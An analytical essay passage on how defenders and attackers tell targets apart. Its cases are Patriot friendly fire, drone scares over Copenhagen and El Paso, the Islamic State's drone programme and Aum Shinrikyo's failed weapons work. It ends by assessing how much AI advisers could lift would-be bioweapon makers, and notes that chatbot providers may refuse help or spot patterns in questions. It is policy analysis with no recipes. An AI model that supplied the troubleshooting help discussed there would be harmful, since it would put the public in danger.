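The Board recommended fixing the encrypted form of IFF, which had performed very poorly in many training exercises and then in Iraq. It also wanted better data links between air-defence systems and more control for the operators.

Giving operators more control helps only if they know when to overrule the computer. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a machine that is nearly always right, since they have to stay alert through long stretches of boredom and then make a judgement within a minute. Hawley considers an automated system with a badly trained crew to be fully automated in practice. Operational tests before the war had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, though Hawley still considered the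 training too short in 2017.

After White's death, the quickest remedy was to restrict firing. The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, forbade their crews to engage anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a crew has time to ask. The order made coalition aircraft safer but left coalition troops less protected. Hawley writes that it in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

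The problem has persisted beyond that generation of equipment. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting and narrowly missed another, as Seck recounts in *Five minutes of chaos*.

### Why the defender carries more of the burden

The Iraqi missile crews had none of these difficulties, because they had no friendly aircraft to avoid and could launch towards coalition troops or Kuwait without knowing who they would hit. The Americans had to find a handful of missiles among tens of thousands of friendly flights. This difference is common when one side attacks a place where the other side's people live or work. An attacker who doesn't care about bystanders can ignore them, but they are usually the people the defender is there to protect, so a defender who kills them helps the attacker.

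The defender's need to discriminate doesn't necessarily mean the attacker wins. Iraq's missiles caused no deaths or damage to coalition forces, and the Patriots' mistakes killed three people. The difficulty of discriminating also depends heavily on the place and time, since the crew of a ship alone at sea can treat an incoming object as hostile far more readily than an airport's defenders can.

### Drones over airports and cities

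Harmless flights outnumber attacks by even more over a city in peacetime than they did over Iraq. New York's police log about 23,000 illegal drone flights a month, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026), which draws on a report by the Police Executive Research Forum, a Washington think tank. If one of those flights in a year were an attack, a system that wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the rest would still raise about 276 false alarms that year. This figure leaves out other objects that people mistake for drones.

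On 22 September 2025 Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for several hours after reports of large drones. Daily Sabah's *Danish police probe drone incident that shut Copenhagen Airport* (2025) reports that police said a skilled operator was responsible, and that they decided not to shoot because of the passengers, the aircraft on the runways and the fuel depots nearby. Nine months later the police closed the case without a suspect. Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026), in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*, quote the chief inspector as saying that the police could neither confirm drone activity nor rule it out. One of that night's sightings was of the police helicopter sent up to search for the drones, according to sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn’t* (2026). Oslo's airport also closed that night, and Norwegian police dropped their inquiry for lack of evidence.

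The fullest official account is Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), in which the Danish Defence Command evaluates the armed forces' response. Military units sent in nearly 200 reports of objects in the air between 22 September and 6 October. The Command concludes that several were drones, judging by soldiers' observations and technical data, and that very probably not all of them were. One object may have been a glider. Reports increased at the same time as the armed forces put more people on watch. For the first week, each report went out under the heading "drone incident", whether or not anyone had confirmed a drone. The Command also admits that it had no clear picture of how much drone activity was normal over its bases, so it could not judge how unusual the situation was.

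On 28 September soldiers at the Borris training area fired 43 rifle shots at a suspected drone. The sky was clear, the marksmen were experienced, and they had watched the object for about five minutes. Several witnesses put it at 150 to 200 metres. According to Militarnyi's *Hybrid War Against Ourselves*, the Danish broadcaster DR later found that a Norwegian passenger plane had been flying over the area at about two kilometres, with lights and a propeller sound that matched the soldiers' descriptions. Forsvarskommandoen, the Danish defence command, checked the air traffic, found no relevant flight over Borris when the soldiers fired, and considers it unlikely that they shot at a manned aircraft. The soldiers had several times as long as the Tornado's attackers, but that wasn't enough to establish what the object was, and the question is still unsettled.

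Correctly identifying a drone doesn't settle who may act against it. In Denmark the police lead any response over civilian sites, and the military assists them. If the police want soldiers to use force, they must request police powers for the unit, and the defence minister must approve. The legal position also depends on who sent the drone. Only a state can violate Danish sovereignty, so an unauthorised flight is by default an ordinary offence and a police matter. Forsvarskommandoen points out that the owner is usually unknown at first. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 the justice minister announced a plan to let infrastructure owners shoot drones down. That would save time, but it would give the decision to people with less training than the marksmen at Borris and probably less information about air traffic.

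The United States has had similar trouble when permission to fire came faster. In February 2026 the Pentagon let Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a high-energy laser near El Paso against what officials took for a Mexican cartel's drone. An official told NPR (2026) that the object now appeared to have been a party balloon. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the city's airspace for what was supposed to be ten days, but reopened it within hours. The FAA had not yet assessed what such a laser could do to aircraft, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. About two weeks later the military used a laser to bring down a "seemingly threatening" drone near the border, and Funk and Toropin (2026) reported that it belonged to CBP. The agency hadn't told the Pentagon it would be flying there, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP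 drone in West Texas*. As with the Tornado, another part of the same side had the information that those who fired lacked.

The problem is easier with drones than it was in Iraq. Drones are slow enough to allow a second check more often than ballistic missiles are, and lasers and jammers may do less damage on the ground than missiles. However, Ukraine's defences are of limited use as a model for Denmark. Forsvarskommandoen, the Danish defence command, notes that Ukraine faces hundreds of explosive drones a day and that Denmark's situation in 2025 was different. A defender can fire at unknown drones when most of them are attacking, but over Copenhagen that rule would mostly hit hobbyists' drones.

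### The cost of attack and defence

*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by Robert Jervis, is the best-known version of a theory in political science about whether technology favours attack or defence. The security dilemma is that steps a state takes to protect itself often frighten its neighbours, who arm in turn. Jervis argued that the danger depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. His simple test was whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence for each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. If it has to spend more, arms races and wars become more likely, because states gain by striking first and can't feel safe by defending.

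Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, turned this into a ratio:

balance = cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory ÷ cost of the defender's forces

A higher number favours the defender. The definition doesn't mention bystanders, but they can change both halves of the fraction. In an invented example, an attacker wants to damage a building rather than take territory, and the building stands in an empty desert. The defender has spent $200,000 on radars and interceptors, and the attacker would need $100,000 worth of drones to get through. If the same building is in a city, the old equipment can still hit drones, but it would hit harmless aircraft too, so the defender buys more sensors, trains staff and sets up a link to air traffic control. Even then the staff sometimes hold fire because they aren't sure what the target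 is, and the attacker can succeed with $80,000 worth of drones.

| | Desert | City |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost of success | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Radars and interceptors | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Telling aircraft apart | $0 | $600,000 |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The defender spends $2 for each dollar the attacker needs in the desert, and $10 in the city. The whole difference comes from the effort to avoid false positives, since the drones are no better in the city. A defender with $800,000 can therefore guard one building instead of four.

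The ratio also leaves out any friendly aircraft the defender shoots down and the hours for which Copenhagen Airport was shut, because it counts only the cost of forces. A defender among bystanders has to add the harm it expects its own mistakes and precautions to cause. In Copenhagen that harm was considerable, even though there may have been no attacker.

### Levy's objection

In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), Jack Levy concluded that the idea of an offense-defense balance was too vague and broad to be useful for theory. Writers had used "the balance" to mean the ease of conquering territory, the character of particular weapons, the relative resources each side needed, or the advantage of striking first. A weapon might reward whoever fires first and still be useless for holding ground, so a claim about the balance may be true in one sense and false in another.

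Glaser and Kaufmann replied by choosing one meaning, the cost ratio, and arguing that critics had exaggerated how hard it is to measure. Military analysts already estimate how a given attack on a given country would go, and measuring the ratio takes the same kind of analysis. Glaser and Kaufmann also assumed that both sides use their forces about as well as they can, so that a general's blunder doesn't count as a change in the balance.

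This answers the charge of vagueness better than the doubts about measurement. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, reports that critics still call the ratio impossible to measure, and that some prefer to count things such as attackers killed per unit of territory taken. Scholars also disagree about whether the balance should cover only technology or also geography, the size of forces and politics. The Patriot case gives some reason to prefer the broader version. The battery was well suited to a sky full of missiles but not to one full of friendly aircraft, so its technical description alone would not have shown how hard it would be to use. The case fits the assumption of competent use less well, because poor training and a misunderstood order were a large part of what went wrong.

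### When the attacker is a small group

The theory was developed for states that want each other's land. Blagden notes that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan after 2001 led scholars to compare terrorists and counterterrorists in similar terms, but some of the original assumptions don't hold in that case.

The largest change is in what counts as success. An army can't take a province with one tank, so a defence that stops most of the attackers has usually done its job. A group that wants to kill or frighten people may need only one weapon to get through, and it can pick an unguarded place because it doesn't have to hold anything afterwards. The cost of the defence then depends on how many places need protection, and spending the example's $800,000 on every airport, stadium and power station in a country would be absurdly expensive. A better measure here would compare what the attacker spends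 with the harm the defender prevents, after accounting for any harm the defence itself causes.

A bad ratio matters less here than it would between equals, though, because a government can outspend a small group many thousands of times. It can also act before the group launches anything. The theory describes armies that already exist, whereas a small group must first acquire a working weapon while keeping its members out of prison. Police looking for the group at that stage have to tell a few dangerous people from many ordinary customers, but they don't have to tell one drone from another.

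## The Islamic State's drones and how armed groups choose weapons

Few armed groups have taken up a new weapon as quickly as the Islamic State took up small drones. It bought commercial models, mostly the four-rotor quadcopters that hobbyists fly, and first used them for filming and scouting. By the spring of 2017 it was dropping explosives from them dozens of times a month in Iraq and Syria. Human pilots flew the drones, and much of their value came from helping the group aim better. This was true even though the group deliberately killed large numbers of civilians, which might make it seem a likely early user of weapons that nobody has to aim.

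### From filming to bombing

Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, dates the Islamic State's first drone purchases and flights to 2014. The group was considering bombing with drones well before it killed anyone that way. Iraqi forces later found flight forms in Mosul that fighters had filled in during 2015, and the forms listed "bombing" as a type of mission. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, takes this as a sign of at least a year's planning.

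In October 2016 explosives hidden in an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. Three months later the group released a video of nearly a dozen bombs falling on its enemies from quadcopters. At the peak, during the battle for Mosul in the spring of 2017, it carried out between 60 and more than 100 such attacks a month. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded US special operations forces, described a day early that year when 70 drones flew, as many as 12 of them overhead at once, and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. Although the coalition's jets controlled the sky, the troops on the ground could only shoot at the drones with small arms.

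Pilots also used the live picture to direct suicide drivers and to correct mortar and rocket fire. In all these uses a person looked at a screen and picked the target, and as of mid-2018 Rassler knew of no case in which the group had flown a drone without human control. A soldier fighting the group near Raqqa in June 2017 said that it used its drones to attack supply lines and ammunition depots 15 or 16 times a day. Those are military targets, and hitting them takes more discrimination than shelling a district does. The group used its drones to hit targets it had chosen, though it also terrorised residents of Mosul from the air.

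Iraqi government forces were dropping bombs from their own quadcopters by April 2017, about three months after the video. They could copy the idea so quickly because it relied on a pilot to tell targets apart, which works as well for a government as for a jihadist group. The Islamic State seems to have done it first mainly because it had no air force and needed a cheap substitute, while the Iraqis could call on American jets.

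### Buying and managing a fleet

The drone unit belonged to the group's Committee for Military Manufacturing and Development. Fighters in two Iraqi provinces filled in the same four-page form, which listed checks to make before and after each flight and had space for comments. The group's central managers evidently wanted comparable records. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, found that the group ran its rocket and mortar factories in much the same way, with written standards and quality inspectors. Rassler thinks the programme grew so quickly because of this bureaucracy and the factories and territory the group had captured.

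The drones and parts came from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers bought some of them through technology firms in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. One died in an air strike in Syria in December 2015, and Spanish police say the other carried on until they arrested him in September 2017. Conflict Armament Research traced nine recovered drones to seven retailers, none of which was among the nine companies known to have sold to the brothers in 2014 and 2015. The Islamic State may therefore have had several separate networks of buyers.

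Most of these sellers had no obvious way to know whom they were supplying. Hobbyists and farmers buy the same goods, and the known purchases from 2014 and 2015 appear to have been legal. But some patterns should have looked odd. In March 2015, one company filled 12 identical orders for drone parts in one day, worth more than $16,000 in total, for delivery to a Turkish town about an hour's drive from territory the group held. The parts were probably for a project to counter American drones, not for the group's own bombers. Each order would have looked normal by itself, so the company could have caught the problem only by looking at them together.

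### Few deaths and a quick decline

Military officials told reporters that the drone bombs killed more than a dozen people. The number of injured is less certain. Rassler writes of dozens, but also quotes a surgeon in Mosul who estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was receiving at least ten drone casualties a day, which would be at least 70 a week.

Even on generous assumptions, the drones killed few people per attack. At 60 attacks a month, the lower end of the peak rate, the group would have made 180 attacks in three months. If it killed 15 people in that time, it made 12 attacks for each death. The real number of attacks per death was probably higher, because the campaign lasted longer than three months.

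Reported drone sightings fell to seven in September 2017. That summer, American aircraft had bombed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders who ran the supply. DJI, a large drone manufacturer, had programmed its products not to fly over much of Iraq and Syria. The group had also lost Mosul, so nobody can say how much each measure contributed to the decline.

Stopping the drones cost far more than flying them. Documents from Mosul showed the group spending thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, while the Pentagon started a $700 million programme to counter small drones. If the group spent $10,000 a month for three years, it would have spent $360,000 in total, and the Pentagon's programme cost nearly 2,000 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the Pentagon was also preparing for drones from Iran, China and Hezbollah.

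### Armed drones in West Africa

Other groups soon copied the idea. Dass names the Kurdistan Workers' Party, the Pakistani Taliban and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian Islamist group whose drone unit helped it take Damascus in 2024. In late 2024, the Islamic State's central leadership sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach drone operations to its West Africa Province (ISWAP), which fights around Lake Chad.

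On 24 December 2024, ISWAP attacked a Nigerian army base with four armed drones and injured at least five soldiers. This was the first known use of drones in direct combat by a terrorist group in the region, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Lake Chad Basin insurgents raise the stakes with weaponised drones*. The timing suggests that the trainers helped, though ISWAP may have been working on drones before the trainers came.

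In October 2025 ISWAP used drones in larger assaults. On the 10th it attacked a base at Ngamdu with explosive drones and rocket-propelled grenades. Officers said seven soldiers died, an internal army memo recorded six deaths and the army publicly reported four, according to AFP's *Jihadists attack Nigerian army base, killing 7 troops* (2025). On the 23rd ISWAP struck Dikwa, Gajibo, Mafa and Katarko in north-eastern Nigeria at the same time. Solano (2026), in *Drone Terror Rising*, reports that five soldiers died and a base burned. The army said it drove the attackers off and killed at least 50, according to Premium Times' *Nigerian Military Confirms Fierce Battles, Says Terrorists Used Armed Drones, RPGs* (2025), but its lower public death toll at Ngamdu is a reason for some doubt about its figures. When ISWAP raided another base in January 2026, an army spokesman called its use of drones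 a significant escalation, according to Arab News' *Drone-backed militants attack Nigerian army base, several soldiers dead* (2026).

ISWAP used drones in these attacks to support fighters on the ground against soldiers in known positions. A Moroccan think tank counted more than 30 drone attacks further west, in the Sahel, between September 2023 and June 2025, 82% of them in the last four months of that period. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate there, has attacked soldiers and civilians with drones.

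### New weapons are mostly improvements

Dolnik (2016), in *Terrorist Innovation*, defines innovation as either introducing a new method or technology or improving an existing capability. Dass reads "new" as new to the group. On that reading, the Islamic State introduced a new method when it dropped bombs from drones, and improved an existing capability when it used drones to correct mortar fire. The definition is too broad to predict much by itself. Dolnik's main finding, which is more useful, is that terrorists never use completely new technologies and have succeeded by adapting and improving what already exists. The drone programme fits this well, since its engineers combined products anyone could buy with munitions armies had used for decades.

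This suggests that groups will first use AI to do familiar work faster, as they have so far. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke found that Islamic State supporters used AI mostly for propaganda and translation. Supporters also discussed using it for weapons, but Broekaert and Clarke found no proof that this talk had led to an attack. Paul Gill, another terrorism scholar, would not call such talk innovation, because in Gill's view an idea counts only once a group carries it out.

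Failure at this stage is weak evidence about what comes later. Broekaert and Clarke describe adoption as a curve with four phases: a group experiments badly, improves its methods while the commercial product gets better, breaks through, and then faces a response from its enemies. Kurdish forces say that the Islamic State tried to attack them with an explosive drone in December 2015, ten months before one killed anyone, and the rest of the programme followed the curve closely. But the curve is drawn from successes, so it leaves out weapons that never broke through. Al-Qaeda spent years trying to acquire chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, recruiting scientists and building laboratories, but never carried out an attack with such weapons. AI-assisted weapons could break through as the Islamic State's drones did, or fail as al-Qaeda's efforts did.

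### Which technologies spread

Audrey Kurth Cronin's book *Power to the People* explains which technologies reach violent groups, using dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle as its main historical cases. A review for Air University Press lists Cronin's criteria, which are that the technologies are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and no longer cutting-edge. A review for the American Physical Society adds that they have several uses, work well with other new technologies and carry symbolic weight. As evidence on access, Cronin cites 1,291 reported bombings from the age of dynamite. The vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, according to War on the Rocks. But factories may have stood near the cities and mines where bombers had other reasons to be, so closeness to a factory probably overstates the effect of supply.

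The quadcopter meets nearly every criterion on Cronin's list. It is cheap and portable, anyone can buy one, and the same machine can scout, film and attack. The footage also made good propaganda. People in Paris and Berlin can buy the same quadcopters, but terrorists there hadn't used them in attacks by August 2025. The list can narrow down which technologies might spread, but not which groups will use them. The American Physical Society's reviewer similarly complained that Cronin didn't make a strong case that terrorists could carry out attacks with newer technologies.

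Applied to AI, the list suggests that armed groups will use ordinary commercial models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, rather than build their own. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* makes the same prediction. Open-weight models are often weaker than the best commercial ones, but Brian Fishman, whom Broekaert and Clarke quote, thinks this weakness will matter less to armed groups because of their "willingness to accept imprecise targeting". This is the careless user's advantage applied to software. That advantage would have made little difference to the Islamic State's drones in 2017, because people did the targeting, but it would matter once software replaced the pilot.

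### Why Iraq and not Europe

The Council of Europe's *Report on the emerging patterns of misuse of technology by terrorist actors* (2025) tries to explain why the same technology spreads in one place and not in another. It names three internal factors (strategy, structure and individuals) and three external ones (relationships, resources and counter-terrorism), and uses them to explain why terrorists in Europe had not adopted armed drones. Setting its account of Europe beside the Islamic State's programme gives this comparison:

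| | Islamic State in Iraq and Syria | Terrorists in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Wanted an answer to coalition air power, and footage | Simpler weapons cost less and work more reliably |
| Structure | A central committee and a drone unit | Mostly lone actors and small cells |
| Individuals | Engineers and scientists among its recruits | Often young and used to technology |
| Relationships | Buyers abroad, but no state sponsor | Little direct contact with experienced groups |
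| Resources | Factories, territory and a monthly budget | Mostly self-funded |
| Counter-terrorism | Bombing from the air, but no police | Effective police and limits on flying |

The explanation is plausible, but almost everything differs between the columns, so the comparison can't show which factor mattered most. State support also fits the explanation poorly. Research that the Council of Europe cites found that most of the successful drone attacks by armed groups involved groups with ties to a state, but the Islamic State built its programme without that support. Holding territory probably gave it much of what a state sponsor would have supplied.

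Dass's Terrorist Innovation Model covers similar factors. Its intrinsic factors are a group's goals, leaders and ideology, its technical ability, and its access to materials, which depends on money and territory. Its extrinsic enablers are technological developments elsewhere, the transfer of knowledge, and adversity. Of these enablers, Dass gives the most weight to knowledge transfer, and the fact that trainers were sent to Nigeria supports this. Adversity is less convincing as a cause because it doesn't predict whether a group will innovate. It supposedly pushed the Islamic State to innovate, but terrorists in Europe also face a much stronger enemy, and the Council of Europe thinks this may have discouraged them from using drones.

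AI affects technical ability and the transfer of knowledge more directly than it affects the other factors. An individual in Europe with a good AI adviser has less need of an experienced group, but advice doesn't replace practice. The Islamic State's car bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul, which Broekaert and Clarke attribute mainly to the deaths of skilled engineers. The group also still sent 13 people to Lake Chad in 2024, when plenty of written and filmed instruction was already online. Even with AI, a lone attacker would still be short of money and risk discovery while buying equipment or practising.

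Europe may not remain an exception. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) reports that lone actors and small cells, from Islamic State supporters to the far right, are increasingly trying to use commercial drones. Dass attributes this to 3D printing, online manuals and how easy drones are to buy.

### Why armed groups keep to guns and bombs

Most armed groups don't experiment much. In their July 2026 CSIS brief, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian report that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. The figure is good evidence that familiar weapons dominate, but it may hide some change, because a grenade dropped from a drone can count as a bombing.

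Byman and Subrahmanian explain this mainly by the consequences of failure. A new bomb that doesn't go off wastes money and embarrasses the group. Testing takes time and further exposes the people involved to informers and surveillance. Most members aren't engineers, and the old weapons already kill and frighten people well enough. A group considering investing in AI has to compare it with guns it already knows how to use.

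The Islamic State avoided several of these obstacles. It controlled cities where it could test equipment without fear of the police, and it lost little money when a quadcopter failed. Its programme is therefore weak evidence that armed groups in general like new technology. The Council of Europe points out that a lack of policing can also give groups less reason to look for new weapons, because they often have plenty of conventional ones.

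Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", making less skilled attackers modestly more competent. Broekaert and Clarke also expect groups to weigh costs, and suggest that they may find simple drones more efficient than ones with added AI. Some other experts are more worried. In *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones*, Ruberry (2026) reports that they think the jihadist movement can no longer mount attacks as sophisticated as those of 11 September 2001, but see equally dangerous threats from advanced technology. The Islamic State's drones were nowhere near as dangerous as those attacks, so the comparison depends on what these technologies might become.

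### What a new weapon adds for someone who will kill anyone

These habits support the objection that people willing to kill at random already have guns and cars, so a new weapon may add little to the harm they can do. Drones may well be ready for indiscriminate use first, as Choussat argues, without making such people much more dangerous. The Islamic State carried out twelve or more drone attacks for each death, which would be a poor result for anyone whose only aim was to kill.

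The objection is strongest when attacks are judged by the number of deaths, but many attackers want something else as well. One reply is that drones let them attack from a distance, so the operator doesn't have to get past guards or die in the attempt. This matters most against a defended place. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Rising Threat of Non-State Actor Commercial Drone Use* gives figures collected by the researcher Håvard Haugstvedt, in which 57.8% of drone attacks by armed groups between 2006 and 2023 were against hard (protected) targets. Most of these attackers were apparently not just looking for the nearest crowd. But the share was 71.4% in Haugstvedt's 2020 article. If the later figures include the same attacks, fewer than 57.8% of the more recent ones were against hard targets. Easier targets seem to make up a growing share of attacks as the technology spreads, which is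 closer to what we would expect from Choussat's argument.

Scale is another possible gain. Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argue in the Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* that changes during the war in Ukraine keep making it easier for armed groups to use more drones, at higher speed and over longer distances. A group with many drones could in principle attack several places at once, which a lone gunman can't do. So far, using many drones has required many trained pilots, which is why the Islamic State ran pilot schools. Reliable autonomy would reduce that need, and an attacker who didn't care who died could use it even before drones could tell targets apart well.

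The third reply is that a weapon can frighten many more people than it kills. The drones killed perhaps 15 people but changed daily life for many others. A Mosul resident said in February 2017 that people couldn't leave the house without checking the sky "every single second". Dass likewise notes that commercial drones can carry little but may have a substantial psychological effect. Some of the fear probably came from novelty, and Rassler thought the group would find it harder to surprise anyone again. Still, the death toll understates what a new weapon offers an attacker who mainly wants to frighten people. Poor aim may even help such an attacker, because then nobody can feel safe.

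The objection holds for attackers who want only to kill as many people as possible, at least with small drones. It is weaker for groups that want to reach guarded places or frighten a city. Analysts have also misjudged such groups by looking at the wrong version of a technology. The terrorism researcher Daveed Gartenstein-Ross admitted that he had dismissed early warnings about drones because analysts imagined terrorists copying America's large Predator drones, but the Islamic State used small ones.

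### Attacks with several drones

Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022), in *A Plague of Locusts*, assessed whether terrorists would use several drones at once. They found attractions including the potential for mass casualties, less risk to the attackers, precision, publicity and the weakness of existing defences. They also found drawbacks, namely the skill required, a steep learning curve and the chance of failure. They expected jihadist and other Middle Eastern militants to be the most likely users, since several of those groups already had experience with single drones.

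Their shorter article, *Swarming Terror*, stresses that many drones are easy to buy but hard to control together. One pilot can manage only a few, and most terrorist cells have only a few members. Affordable drones also carry little, so terrorists will compare them with simpler ways of doing the same damage.

Kallenborn and colleagues also coin the term "mass discriminatory terrorism" for an attack that kills a large number of chosen individuals and few others. A group that wanted to do this would have to solve much the same recognition problem as an army trying to spare bystanders, and better recognition software would help both. Such software could let the group kill selectively on a scale that guns and car bombs have never allowed, but it would add almost nothing to an attack on a random crowd.

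## Aum Shinrikyo and whether AI removes what held it back

Aum Shinrikyo is the strongest counterexample to the idea that people who don't care whom they kill find new weapons easy to use. The Japanese sect had money, trained scientists and years with little police interference. By the early 1990s it wanted to kill large numbers of people and didn't much care whom. Yet its biological weapons apparently never made anyone ill, and the nerve gas it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed far fewer people than a group hoping to bring about the end of the world must have wanted.

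Much of what outsiders know about the weapons programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011; second edition 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned them closely about biological weapons, because only the chemical weapons had killed anyone. The study therefore depends a good deal on people recalling their own failures almost twenty years later, and some details remain uncertain.

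### A rich sect and a failed programme

*Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by the nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek, traces how the sect developed. Bleek worked on the early stages of Danzig's research. Shoko Asahara started the group as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it.

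The violence also grew in stages. In 1989 members killed a follower who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 the sect spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Asahara then ordered his followers to acquire a biological weapon. Over the next few years they released large amounts of material they believed to be deadly, but nobody seems to have fallen ill.

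Aum Shinrikyo worked on chemical weapons alongside biological ones, and came to rely on them as the biological ones failed. In 1994 the sect released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto to try to kill a group of judges. Fox News' *Study* reports that the judges survived and eight people in a nearby apartment building died. The sect's indifference to the neighbours did not help it reach its targets.

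In Tokyo the following March, the sect did not have this problem because it was attacking a crowd. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. *Toxic Terror*, a book on chemical and biological terrorism, concludes that a conventional bombing would probably have killed more people, though it might not have caused the same fear. The sect had spent years and millions of dollars on a weapon that was worse at killing than those most armed groups already use.

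### Skill, secrecy and a leader nobody corrected

Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work on viruses, and another senior member was a doctor. Neither had much practice with the bacteria the sect was trying to grow. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that such work takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Scholars call this tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. An experienced biologist, for example, can often see that a culture looks wrong before any test confirms it. Danzig thought that chemistry depended less on it, provided the chemist had suitable training, which fits the sect's greater success with chemical weapons than with biological ones.

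Secrecy made the lack of practice harder to fix. The sect avoided legitimate scientific suppliers, presumably because it feared that investigators could trace the orders. Its leaders couldn't ask an outside bacteriologist what they were doing wrong. About a dozen people in the inner circle both planned the attacks and carried them out, including driving the trucks. When police arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the others thought a raid was coming and dismantled their weapons facilities, which the police didn't know existed. Danzig's team called the policing "remarkably lax", but found that even occasional, unrelated police action made the sect shelve its programmes several times.

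Lax investigation did help the sect in one way. Neighbours once complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

Asahara was also a bad manager of research. The sect's weapons projects started and stopped as his interests changed. Members looked into plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, visited an archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines, and bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium. CNAS reports that senior members exaggerated their own projects' progress to please him. So the one person who could have stopped a hopeless project, or demanded proof that it was succeeding, was told it was going well. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that cults may be the organisations least suited to such a programme, because a paranoid, sometimes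 violent atmosphere full of fantasy is bad for scientific judgement.

The accidents show how closely user safety is tied to a weapon's reliability. One member fell into a vat of what was supposed to be a deadly toxin, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning. Others breathed in material they were releasing and stayed well. They survived because the weapon didn't work. Bleek thinks that if the sect had solved its earlier problems, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to something lethal.

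Bleek calls the failure overdetermined: whatever the main cause was, enough other obstacles remained to stop the sect anyway. Multiplication shows why that matters. If a project has to get past several independent obstacles, its chance of success is

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of getting past one of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are five obstacles and a group has a 30% chance with each. It succeeds about 0.24% of the time. A perfect textbook that raises one of the five chances to 90% lifts the total only to 0.73%. Something that raised all five to 60% would lift it to 7.8%, which is 32 times the original figure. A technology that helps a little with everything can therefore be more dangerous than one that nearly abolishes a single difficulty.

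Real obstacles aren't independent, so a single factor can raise or lower a group's chances at several stages at once. A more sensible leader than Asahara, for example, might have raised the sect's. Bleek stresses that the sect failed as much because of bungling as because the work was inherently difficult, and that another group may be less inept.

The sect also kept trying. Danzig compared the threat from such cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded. In the invented example, a group that makes ten independent attempts has about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once with the original odds, and about a 55% chance with the improved odds. Each attempt also gives the police another chance to notice, though they mostly failed to notice Aum's.

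Because Aum was indifferent to bystanders, it didn't have to identify targets in Tokyo. It still had to make a working weapon and survive making it, and it found both hard. One case can't show that every group indifferent to bystanders would struggle in the same way, and this case is very unusual. But Aum's biological programme is the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run, and it gives little support to the view that such weapons are easy to make for anyone without scruples.

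### What an AI adviser could replace

A group like Aum could now consult an AI model with far more knowledge of microbiology than Endo had. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of specialists on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Models can also suggest what went wrong based on photographs or video, so they can provide some of what people once learned only by working beside an expert.

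Using a chatbot instead of recruiting a bacteriologist would also help a sect keep its plans secret, since a recruit might be horrified and go to the police. But the company that runs the chatbot may refuse to help or notice a pattern in the questions, a risk the sect wouldn't face with a stolen textbook. Buying materials and equipment would still leave traces.

AI would probably help less with leadership. An accurate technical assessment might have shown Asahara in 1990 that his programme was producing nothing of use. But the sect had already tested its product on mice, which stayed healthy, and it went ahead anyway, so it could have ignored an AI's advice too. A better organised group would get more from the same advice, but it might also weigh the drawbacks and decide to stay with guns and bombs.

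Someone also has to carry out the advice by hand. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps for a user) can now operate some laboratory equipment, which could in time make manual skill less important. Until that equipment is common and available to people who need to hide their purpose, the practical question is how much a good AI model improves an unskilled person's laboratory work.

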